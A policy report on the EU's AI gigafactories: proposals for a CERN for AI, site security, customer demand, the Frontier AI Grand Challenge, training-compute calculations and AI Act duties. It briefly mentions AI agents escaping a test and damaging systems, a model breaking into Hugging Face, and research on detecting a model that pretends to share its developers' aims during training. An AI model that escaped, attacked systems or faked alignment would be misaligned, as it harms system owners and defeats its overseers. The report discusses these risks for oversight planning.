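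The Centre for Future Generations wants the research institution as well as the computing power. Its first report on the idea, *CERN for AI*, made the scientific problem of trustworthy AI the institution's core mission. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out how such an institution could operate. National representatives would control strategy, with votes partly weighted by each country's contribution. Two independent expert boards would advise them, and one would also audit the institution and publish some of its findings.

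Programmes with sensitive results would go into a higher security tier, where in-house teams would do nearly all the work. The institution would publish the weights of its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and let customers use them only there. Petropoulos and colleagues also favour public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do while they are still in training.

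Other proposals would change existing programmes. Juijn and Janků, in *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, want one gigafactory to be protected against well-resourced attackers, which is Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. They also want a research institution to guide how Europe uses the sites, because few European companies besides Mistral have the experience to use so much computing power. The Future Society would dedicate at least one site to Levels 4 and 5.

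| Proposal | What it would create | Who would run it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | A laboratory that builds and studies advanced models | A new joint undertaking under national representatives | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Juijn and Janků | One high-security gigafactory and a research institution | The site's consortium and a new European research body | Extra security at one site, plus the institution |
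| The Future Society | At least one gigafactory reserved for highly sensitive work, with hardware verification | The site's consortium | Extra security and hardware at that site |
| Bas and Acelas | A computing fund for evaluators, possibly followed by a secure cluster | The AI Office, using EuroHPC machines | A share of existing capacity; significant new investment for the cluster |

A CERN for AI would cost at least 15 times the roughly €2 billion of public money firmly committed to the gigafactories. Bas and Acelas cite other estimates of €35–120 billion, spread over three to seven years. Europe would need a new budget and a new institution, so this is hardly a realistic way to have evaluators ready by 2028.

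The computing fund is much easier, and it would address a specific obstacle. When Bas and Acelas wrote in 2024, EuroHPC's access scheme for AI projects let each project use at most 10% of its computing time to run trained models, which is how evaluators use most of theirs.

In a CERN for AI, the same institution would build models and audit them, even if its auditors were protected from management. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead combines development by a public-private partnership with testing by government AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Germany is planning an institute that could do some of this testing, though LawAI notes that it would have no regulatory powers. For the gigafactories, separating development from evaluation seems better, because the public bodies buying computing time will want the sites to succeed.

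### Whether a model behind the frontier adds risk

The Future Society estimated in May that the largest foreign data centres could have about 50 times the capacity of a gigafactory when the first gigafactories open, and 200 times by 2030. A model trained at a gigafactory would then probably be well behind the best American and Chinese models. Criminals would use the stronger models, so the European one might add little danger, and testing it could waste scarce experts' time.

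For misuse by outsiders, however, a model should be compared with those they can already use freely. Leading developers generally run their strongest models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and ban customers. A weaker model with published weights has no such controls, and could add risk if it was better than other downloadable models at something dangerous. If it was no better, the objection would be right. Evaluators can compare the models by giving them the same tests, which is far cheaper than a full investigation.

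But an accident can do harm whether or not a stronger model exists elsewhere. For example, agents that escape from a test in Spain can damage the systems they reach even if California has a more capable model. The frontier is also advancing, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities behind the July attack soon. A European model trained in mid-2028 and two years behind the frontier would be about as capable as the model that broke into Hugging Face.

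The objection is strongest on the risk of theft. A foreign government has little reason to steal a model worse than its own, so it would be hard to justify the highest level of security at all seven sites. Neither Juijn and Janků nor The Future Society asks for that.

### Whether conditions would drive bidders away

The EU is paying for only a small part of each site, so a consortium unsure of its business case might think the public money doesn't justify the cost of evaluation. Its customers might also worry about their trade secrets.

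How much a condition would deter bidders depends on what it requires. Reserving part of the public access time for evaluators would cost the consortium almost nothing, since the EU and member states are paying for those hours anyway. The amount reserved need not be large. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI models to analyse the July attack, less than half a percent of what the EU is offering one medium site for Phase 1. That figure excludes staff, and a permanent programme would cost more.

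High security is expensive, but it could also bring in business. The Future Society argues that developers and governments increasingly require it before they give anyone access to advanced models. Testimony published by RAND suggests that securing strategic data centres would improve Europe's access to advanced chips.

A review of very large training runs would be the hardest condition to get accepted. It would affect few customers, but they might be the ones renting the most capacity, and they could take their business elsewhere. EuroHPC could stop them from avoiding the review by switching gigafactories if it put the same clause in every contract, but they could still rent a private data centre.

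## The case that the gigafactories will not produce frontier models

Critics of the programme, mostly at think tanks and in the technology press, doubt that anyone will attempt a very large training run at the gigafactories. They expect the sites to be used mostly for running and adapting models that others trained elsewhere, and American companies may be among the biggest customers. If no one attempts a very large training run, a review of such runs would have little use.

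This view combines the claim that no model from a gigafactory will rank among the best in the world, for which the evidence is strong, with the much less certain claim that nobody will train a large model there at all. The second claim matters more for oversight, because the AI Act's threshold is a fixed amount of computing that doesn't rise by itself as the best models improve.

### The size of the sites

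The largest sites matter most for training, so the number of data centres understates the gap between the US, which has about 5,400, and Europe, which has about 3,400, according to Cloudscene figures that Euronews reported in May. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five American sites, serving Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, would each reach about one gigawatt during 2026. A large gigafactory must have at least 150 MW for computing, but only once it reaches full size. Even after allowing for cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI's figure includes, each American site would have at least five times that minimum, several years earlier. As mentioned, The Future Society expects a far wider gap by 2028.

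Chinese companies disclose much less, so there are no comparable figures for their largest sites. In early 2025, researchers at Epoch AI listed the world's known AI supercomputers and found that about 75% of the listed computing power was in the US and 15% in China. The list covered at most a fifth of the world's total.

The sites are very large by European standards. Stan estimated that each would have roughly four times the power of the biggest data centre now running in the EU, and that all seven together would exceed the EU's current AI capacity.

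Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, assumes that the computing power a country controls increasingly determines whether it can build advanced AI. The relation is looser for individual developers. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral's newest large model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters and is the best from outside the US and China. But Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave it a score of 38, behind openly released models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

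All four of those companies are Chinese, and US export controls restrict which chips they can buy. Their lead over Europe's best developer suggests that Europe lacks more than hardware, and that a capable team could do more with a modest site than the chip counts imply.

### Customers for a whole site

*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief on who might use the gigafactories, makes the most detailed argument about demand. The think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published it jointly. The main objection, as the foundation's technology project reframe[Tech] summarises it, is that the plan responds to Europe's past shortage of computing power and overlooks whether enough customers will want the new supply. Kyosovska and Renda (2025) of the Centre for European Policy Studies similarly ask, in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, whether the sites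 will become "cathedrals in the desert".

Mistral would be the obvious customer for a very large training run, but it is building its own data centres. In February it announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden, and in March it raised hundreds of millions of euros for a facility near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Converge Digest reports an earlier plan for Mistral to install 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems in stages at several locations. Each system counts as at least two H100s, so the full order would exceed the Phase 1 minimum for a medium gigafactory, though it would be spread across several sites. Techzine asks who else in Europe would commit to training at this scale.

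Bidders have to show that they have customers, for example through letters of intent or signed contracts, but the tender allows those customers to come from anywhere in the world, so a gigafactory could have none in Europe. Open Future points out that hyperscalers can act as anchor customers, particularly in the first phase. In an impact assessment for another proposed law, the Commission expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65% of the demand for European data centres by 2028.

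American companies have bigger sites at home for training and would more likely rent European capacity to run finished models for European customers. Start-ups might not supply the missing demand for training, since their engineers tend to value efficiency and ease of use over sovereignty, as *The AI Gigafactory* notes. The article discusses pooling demand from start-ups and research laboratories so they can bargain together, but warns that the EU could still end up subsidising the companies it wants to depend on less.

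The tender also pushes operators to serve many customers. A site that starts with a few large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for broadening its customer base. But a frontier training run requires one customer to use most of the chips for months while the operator turns others away. Public buyers also want much of their computing time for finished AI services.

For these reasons, the sites will probably mostly run and adapt existing models. But a training run needs only one customer, and a new site will probably have spare capacity before its other customers arrive. An operator with loans to repay would have good reason to offer a European developer a few months of computing time at a discount.

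### Money, chips and electricity

The sceptics' financial argument is that a site can train a frontier model only if somebody pays for enough chips, and most of the public money for the expansion doesn't exist yet. Stan reported that when reporters asked about the money in July, a senior official called the sum a "best estimate" and said, "We cannot pre-empt the decisions about the next MFF" (the EU's long-term budget). By then, the programme had already been delayed several times. Private investors could pay for a larger site, but they would need to see the demand first.

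Dependence on American chips is a weaker reason to doubt that the sites will produce frontier models. Eighteen members of the European Parliament warned the Commission about relying on a single chip supplier, according to Techzine. But this dependence undermines the claim to sovereignty much more than the ability to train a model, because as long as the US government allows exports, a European developer can train on the same Nvidia processors that many American developers use.

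A more practical problem is that electricity costs two to three times as much in Europe as in the US or China. Suppose a large gigafactory runs at 150 MW for 100 days, with electricity at €100 per megawatt-hour. The electricity costs €36 million, against €12–18 million at American or Chinese prices. If the site cost €4 billion and lasts five years, 100 days of use account for about €220 million of that. The difference in electricity prices therefore adds roughly a tenth to the cost of the run, which is a disadvantage but hardly enough to decide where a developer trains.

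Getting enough electricity to one site may be harder than paying for it. Large AI sites, including gigafactories, can each need hundreds of megawatts from already strained grids, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*. Maria Nowicka, who wrote the paper, warns that without urgent reform Europe's AI projects could become stranded assets, meaning investments that never earn back what they cost. A consortium that can't get a large enough grid connection might split its chips between locations, which would make a very large training run harder.

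### Behind the frontier but above the threshold

Given these arguments, a gigafactory is very unlikely to produce a world-leading model, at least in the first years. But a developer might still train a systemic-risk model there, because it is now possible to pass the EU's threshold while remaining far behind the leaders. Mistral probably did so with Large 2, released in July 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the model took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the threshold.

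A low overall ranking is also weak evidence about particular dangers. Large 4 trails several Chinese models on the general index, but Downing reports that its best result came on a cybersecurity test. Such a model could deserve careful evaluation of its hacking abilities even if few people would choose it for other work.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition the Commission has already held, is the clearest evidence that somebody in Europe will try to train a very large model with public support. The Commission launched it with EuroHPC on 13 February 2026 to support one project. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) specifies an open model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, which the Commission wants to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's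 total computing capacity for one year, on one or more of its supercomputers.

Few European developers could have qualified. A private company had to lead the project, though academic partners could join, and applicants needed experience building models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. They also needed expertise in all the EU's official languages. The companies also had to be established in the EU, be under EU control, and commit to open science and compliance with the AI Act, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

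On 19 June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its partners include Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation (Petryszyn, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*, 2026). The consortium will develop an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

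Domyn builds AI for banks, governments and heavy industry. It has some experience at this scale, including models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters (heise online, *400 Billion Parameter Model*). It has also used public computing before. In July 2025, EuroHPC awarded it five million node hours (a node is one of the servers that make up a supercomputer) over six months on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, for a much smaller model of 3–4 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, *Domyn Edge*).

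Domyn (2026) calls the new award one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. Neither the company nor the Commission has stated its size in chip-hours. A 2.5% share of JUPITER, EuroHPC's most powerful machine, would be about 600 H100s. The award is a share of the whole network, so the total is larger, but it is still a tiny fraction of the 25,000 H100-equivalents that a medium gigafactory needs to open. With so little computing power, EUROPA is unlikely to match the best American models.

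The parameter count also does not determine whether the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission encouraged a mixture-of-experts design, as in DeepSeek's V3, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. This reduces training compute, so EUROPA could meet the 400-billion-parameter requirement and still stay below the EU's threshold.

The Commission's launch and award notices do not separately require safety testing. The commitment to comply with the AI Act would require such tests if the model were classed as posing systemic risk, but a model below the threshold might not be tested. This omission is significant because the competition's winner has to make the finished model widely available.

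If EUROPA's year of computing began soon after the award, it will end in the second half of 2027, before any gigafactory is likely to open. The EU may therefore have to decide sooner than the gigafactory timetable suggests how to examine a large model trained with public help. The competition also weakens the sceptics' argument about demand, because by 2028 Domyn and its partners should have experience with a very large training run and may well want more computing power for the next one.

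### Other developers and the bidders

The Commission plans to support another frontier model through its research programme. Its *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, a call for proposals for 2027, asks for a model that can handle several kinds of data, use tools and solve problems autonomously. The call gives safety much more weight than the Grand Challenge did, and supports research on automated testing and ways to detect sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims during training. But these are possible research subjects, and the call doesn't require an independent evaluator to test the finished model. The call directs the project to the AI Factories for computing. Work that starts in late 2027 or 2028 could still be under way when the first gigafactory opens, and might move there.

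Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is instead running a €125 million competition to create up to three frontier AI laboratories over 24 months, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. The winners could receive up to €1 billion in further funding. SPRIND told applicants to look for a new kind of AI architecture rather than try to catch up with OpenAI. A laboratory that finds one may not need a whole gigafactory to produce a dangerous model.

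OpenEuroLLM, a group of research institutions and companies that builds open models for European languages, works on a smaller scale. In December 2025 it became the first AI project to receive strategic access to several EuroHPC centres, with more than ten million GPU hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), equivalent to running about 1,140 chips non-stop for a year. Its models have 9 billion and 32 billion parameters (OpenEuroLLM, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*), far fewer than the Grand Challenge requires.

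Most of the companies known to be bidding for gigafactories don't develop AI models. EuroHPC hasn't published a list of bidders, so this is based on companies that have announced their plans. None of the Nordic-Baltic group's five members is a model developer. According to Stan, Nokia would connect the sites, while Nscale and Verda would provide platforms on which customers train and run models. The group plans to combine sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, so a frontier training run would depend on the largest site.

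Spain's consortium includes an AI company, Multiverse Computing, which is best known for compressing existing models so that they run on less hardware. The company could use a good deal of capacity without training a frontier model. The known membership therefore supports the sceptics, although a developer could rent time at a site without joining the consortium that owns it.

### Three meanings of "publicly trained"

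The term "publicly trained" can refer to different arrangements. A public body might develop the model, or a company might develop it with computing time that the EU or a member state has bought. A company might also rent the computing itself at a gigafactory that receives public support, in which case the public has helped finance the site but has no direct part in the model.

| Arrangement | Closest example so far | Main obstacle |
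|---|---|---|
| A public body trains the model | OpenEuroLLM, which also includes companies | No public institution in Europe has the staff and budget for a frontier model |
| A developer uses public access time | EUROPA, on EuroHPC's supercomputers | Public buyers have only part of each site, and much of their time is for other services |
| A private firm pays for time at a subsidised site | None, since no site is open | No developer has publicly committed to a large training run |

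A model trained by a public body is the least likely of these. The institutions that might train one, such as a CERN for AI, exist only as proposals, and the Commission insisted on a private leader even for its own Grand Challenge.

The first gigafactory model above the EU's threshold will more likely come from a developer using public access time. The EU already gives selected projects large amounts of computing, and EUROPA shows that companies will compete for it. Extending this practice to the gigafactories would require no new institution. But the public buyers would have to reserve enough time at one site, and some developers might prefer to finish sooner at a private data centre.

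A much larger run, taking most of a site for several months, would more plausibly come from a paying private customer, because the public buyers won't own enough of the site's computing time. A company could also combine the two by developing a model with public access time and then paying for the final run. In each case, the company that develops and releases the model would normally be the provider under the AI Act, whoever paid for the chips.

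A private customer might also have more freedom in how it uses the site. Under the tender, a global anchor customer can keep control over the capacity and services it offers its own users, and those services may fall outside the gigafactory's general sovereignty conditions. Open Future notes that the operator still has to apply safeguards to the infrastructure and screen end users. But if an American cloud company rented part of a site and let a customer train a model there, two contracts could separate European authorities from the developer.

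## How large a model the sites and the public share could train

A customer with a full-size gigafactory to itself could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a few days and reach 10^26 in a few weeks. Even the smallest permitted Phase 1 site would need only about 12 days to reach 10^25 and four months to reach 10^26. Public bodies have firm funding for only a small share of the computing time. At a large site, that share could probably still train a model above 10^25 within a year, but reaching 10^26 might take more than four years.

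### From chips to training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula for estimating training compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve. In training it is always below 1 because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

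An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (9.89 × 10^14) with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s together perform

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and the site needs 2.9 days to reach 10^25. The same calculation for the other sizes gives these times, in days:

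| Site | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 12 | 122 | 1,219 |
| Medium gigafactory, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 12 | 117 | 1,170 |
| Large gigafactory, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 7 | 73 | 731 |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 4 | 39 | 390 |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 3 | 29 | 293 |

A large gigafactory could repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) in 28 days in Phase 1, or 11 days at full size. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take almost ten months at full size. Few developers would want to wait that long, since better chips and training methods would appear in the meantime.

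Europe could train a model above the systemic-risk threshold without a gigafactory. JUPITER could do it in 12 days if it ran nothing else, which is unlikely. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER was fifth in the November TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers in which most private AI sites don't take part. Alice Recoque, an exascale supercomputer, is due in 2027. "Exascale" refers to its speed on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, and EuroHPC doesn't seem to have published its capacity in H100-equivalents.

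All these times are for chips that are in one place and run without long interruptions. If a large gigafactory has 75,000 H100-equivalents at its main location and the rest elsewhere, the row for 75,000 is the better guide.

### Utilisation and number formats

The assumption of 40% utilisation is reasonable but uncertain. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which implies utilisation of about 35%. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Training time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a full-size large site would need 59 days to perform 10^26 floating-point operations at 20% utilisation, and 20 days at 60%.

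In the tender, EuroHPC JU asks bidders to report how much of their chips' capacity they use during training and sets a much higher target, above 85%. This probably refers to the share of time the chips are busy, which can be high even when they do well under half the arithmetic they are capable of.

The number format can matter even more. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic in training V3. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. At the same utilisation, a developer who used only 8-bit numbers would therefore reach 10^26 operations at a large site in 15 days instead of 29. In practice the gain is smaller, because some steps need more precise numbers and the chips wait more often for data.

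### What an H100-equivalent measures

Bidders will mostly install chips newer than the H100, so EuroHPC JU uses an index to convert them to H100-equivalents. Each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, counts as 7.26. A consortium could therefore meet the requirement of 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 13,800 Rubin chips in 192 cabinets. The Phase 1 minimum of 40,000 would take about 5,500 chips.

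The index is only partly a measure of training speed. For each number format, EuroHPC combines a chip's arithmetic speed, C, with the speed its memory can support, M:

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

The result is always below the smaller of the two, so fast arithmetic does little to raise the result of a chip with slow memory. EuroHPC then adds up the results for the different number formats, weighting 32-bit at 5%, 16-bit at 35%, 8-bit at 37.5% and 4-bit at 22.5%, and divides the total by the H100's.

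Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models, though some have begun to train with them. The H100 doesn't support them, so it scores zero on the 4-bit part of the index, where newer chips score highly. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for Rubin give about 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit, 1.75 × 10^16 in 8-bit and 3.5 × 10^16 in 4-bit training. With these figures and Rubin's memory speed, EuroHPC's formula gives a score of about 7.3, almost exactly the official one. About 40% of that score comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

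For training, a Rubin chip therefore equals about four H100s in 16-bit and nearly nine in 8-bit. The next table shows how many days a site would need for 10^26 FLOP if it had just enough Rubin chips to meet each minimum, again at 40% utilisation.

| Minimum in H100-equivalents | Rubin chips | Days if all were H100s, 16-bit | Days with Rubin, 16-bit | Days with Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
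| 25,000 | 3,400 | 117 | 210 | 48 |
| 40,000 | 5,500 | 73 | 131 | 30 |
| 75,000 | 10,300 | 39 | 70 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 13,800 | 29 | 53 | 12 |

The simple estimate of 29 days for a large site could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. A run of 10^27 FLOP could take from four months to nearly a year and a half. By 2028, consortia may be able to buy chips newer than Rubin, and the balance between formats could shift again.

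The index also leaves out how fast the chips can exchange data with each other, which is crucial in a large training run. A single Rubin chip scores 7.27, slightly more than the same chip scores in a cabinet where very fast links connect it to 71 others. EuroHPC does consider the network elsewhere in its evaluation, giving up to 8 of 100 technical points for the computing and networking equipment and up to 15 for results on standard training and inference tests. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents could still differ a good deal in how well they train a large model.

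### Sites above the minimum size

Consortia get a better score, but no extra EU money, for exceeding the minimum. In Phase 1, a large site earns 5 points for 40,000 H100-equivalents and 25 points for 70,000. At full size, it earns 5 points for 100,000 and 25 points for 200,000. Going from the bottom to the top of either scale adds 5 points to a final score out of 100, which could decide a close competition.

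A Phase 1 site with 70,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 42 days. A full-size site with 200,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in 15 days and 10^27 FLOP in about five months.

The electricity requirements leave room for even more chips. EuroHPC expects a large site to need 20 to 50 MW for its first 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 to 1.25 kW each. At those rates, the 150 MW that EuroHPC generally requires at full size would support 120,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. With 300,000, a developer could train a 10^27 FLOP model in just over three months. The extra chips would need funding, but the consortium would already have the power supply.

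### What the public money buys

In answers written before the tender, EuroHPC JU said the EU and the states would receive a percentage of a site's computing capacity over five years in return for their money. That percentage depends on the price of computing time, which bidders propose and EuroHPC hasn't published.

To show how it will score bids, EuroHPC includes sample prices in the tender: €2.50 per chip-hour for development services (Layers 1 and 2) and €3.50 for finished AI services (Layer 3). These aren't market prices, and the chip is imaginary. If they applied to an H100-equivalent, the average price per chip-hour would be €2.90 at a large site, where 60% of the first contract's time is for development, and €3.00 at a medium site, where half is.

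For a large site in Phase 1, the EU and the states together have at least €400 million, or €80 million a year. At €2.90 per chip-hour, this buys 27.6 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to running 3,150 H100s all the time. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, including 2.4 × 10^25 in the time for development.

| Phase 1 | One medium site | One large site | All seven sites |
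|---|---|---|---|
| Public money per year | €40 million | €80 million | €400 million |
| H100-equivalents running continuously | 1,520 | 3,150 | 15,500 |
| Share of the minimum capacity | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| FLOP per year | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| FLOP per year for development | 0.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

A year of the public development time at a large site could therefore train a model at more than twice the EU threshold. The same time at a medium site would fall just short. All seven sites together would exceed 10^26, but a developer couldn't easily combine them for one training run, because they will be far apart and run by different operators.

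This computing time is also divided among several owners. The EU pays for half of it, and each state decides how to use the time it has bought. The EU's half of the development time at a large site comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is just enough to train a model above the threshold if the EU gives nobody else any of that time. Developers also need chip-hours for experiments before the main run, even though the Commission generally doesn't count experiments that only teach the developers something.

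The price is the weakest part of this estimate. If a consortium offered Rubin chips at €7.26 an hour, an H100-equivalent would cost €1 an hour. The public money would then buy about 9,100 H100-equivalents at a large site, or 23% of the Phase 1 minimum, and the development time would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half.

The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If the states match that exactly, the two together pay up to 34%. The price of computing time also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and interest, so the public share should stay below about a third of the site unless the consortium sells at a loss or the states pay more than their match.

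The same cap could reduce the public money at a site that installs only the minimum. A large site must spend nearly €1.2 billion to receive the full €200 million. With 5,500 Rubin chips, that is more than €210,000 per chip, including its share of the servers, network and storage, which seems too high. A consortium would probably have to install more than the minimum to collect the full amount, or accept less and sell the public buyers fewer hours.

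If the EU finds the money for phase 2, it and the states could spend up to another €1.6 billion at each large site. Spending this over five years at the same price would bring the public share to about 15,700 H100-equivalents, or 16% of the full-size minimum. If 60% of that share still went to development, that would be enough to train a 10^26 model in about ten months. The public buyers could also devote more of their computing time to development.

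### Getting enough chips at once

An average of 3,150 chips over a year can mean 3,150 chips every day or the whole Phase 1 site for 29 days. Both cost the same, but a developer can train a model much faster with the whole site. If the development time at a large site came as a steady supply of about 1,900 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take five months and one of 10^26 FLOP more than four years. If the developer could use all 40,000 chips at once, it would use up the year's development time in 17 days, and the model would pass 10^25 FLOP after seven days.

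Under one clause of the tender, when the public buyers need it for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large foundation model, the consortium should give them computing power as "a single, undivided allocation" with priority over other work. But it has to do so only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and the two sides settle the details by agreement. The clause sets no minimum number of chips and no deadline.

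How much the clause helps the public buyers will depend on how busy the site is. An operator with empty capacity in its first months could easily lend them 10,000 chips for a month, enough for 10^25 FLOP, and take the hours back later. An operator that has promised most of its chips to a cloud company would have much less to offer, and could reasonably say it had made its best efforts.

For a project in several countries, EuroHPC buys time at the largest site in each host country. If only one of these sites reaches gigafactory size, EuroHPC divides the EU money among them in proportion to their number of chips. In its example, a site with 40,000 H100-equivalents gets four-fifths of the money and one with 10,000 gets the rest. The time at the smaller site is of little use for a training run at the larger one. For a project within a single country, EuroHPC instead buys all of the EU's time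 at the largest site.

### Models with 400 billion parameters

A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to whether it passes the threshold. The Commission also gives the formula C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, which uses the total number of parameters and applies only to some dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters should count, because using the total would overstate its training compute many times over.

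Meta has released a model of each kind at almost the same size. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, all active, is well above the EU threshold. Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

less than a quarter of the threshold and about a seventeenth of the figure for Llama 3.1.

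A 400-billion-parameter model with all its parameters active passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is little by current standards. With 100 billion active, it needs 16.7 trillion tokens, and with 40 billion, about 42 trillion. EUROPA, the model from the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, could fall on either side of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that level takes about 800 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation, and EUROPA's award is equivalent to somewhat more than 600 H100s for a year.

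A developer near the threshold also has to count computing power used outside the main training run. If it generates training data with a model and doesn't make the data public, the Commission counts the computing power used to generate all of it, including any data the developer discards. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To produce some of those tokens, it had another model of the same size generate 6 trillion tokens of text and kept only the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total just over the threshold of 10^25.

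On the other hand, the Commission does not count the computing power used to train a larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. Meta used a much bigger model, Behemoth, to help train Maverick in this way. A European developer could do the same with a strong open model from elsewhere and get a more capable model than its own training compute suggests.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

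## What the AI Act would require of such a model

Suppose that in 2029 a consortium of European companies and research institutes rents a large gigafactory at full size, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to publish its weights. A separate company runs the site. The training run takes 88 days at 40% utilisation. The model passes the AI Act's threshold on the third day and finishes at 30 times that level, so the Act would cover it even if the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold by then.

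The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the developers of this model to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to get permission to train or release it. The Commission can demand information and access, request changes, impose fines and, as a last resort, keep the model off the market. Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies before release.

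### Planning and notification

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks. They report the estimate to two significant digits and explain how they reached it.

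Article 52 requires the developers to notify the Commission, but they can start training without waiting for a reply, and the Act sets no higher level of compute at which they would need approval. If they settled on their compute estimate the day training began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, they would already have used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP by then. If they never notified the Commission, it could classify the model on its own initiative and fine them.

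The details of how compute is counted don't matter for a model at 30 times the threshold. They matter more for developers who build on someone else's model, which is a likely use of the gigafactories. These developers have to count the compute used to train the original model as well as their own. Developers don't have to count compute used for safety tests, so testing a model can't push it over the threshold.

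Under a separate rule, a company that retrains another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the new version, and so responsible for it, only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which a medium gigafactory in Phase 1 could perform in four days. A European company that heavily retrained a large Chinese model could therefore take on the full duties for a systemic-risk model without training one from scratch.

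### Contesting the classification

The developers can use their notification to claim the exception for models that pose no systemic risk. This could be a realistic option for a model from a gigafactory, because the Act measures a model against the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this standard will rise as models improve. If the best American models are far ahead by 2029, the developers can argue that theirs is no longer among the most advanced.

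If the model's providers claimed that it posed no systemic risk, they would have to prove it, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and exceeding it by a factor of 30 would count against them. They couldn't rely on safeguards they had added or planned to add, because the Commission treats these as ways to manage a systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none. Their duties would continue while the Commission decides.

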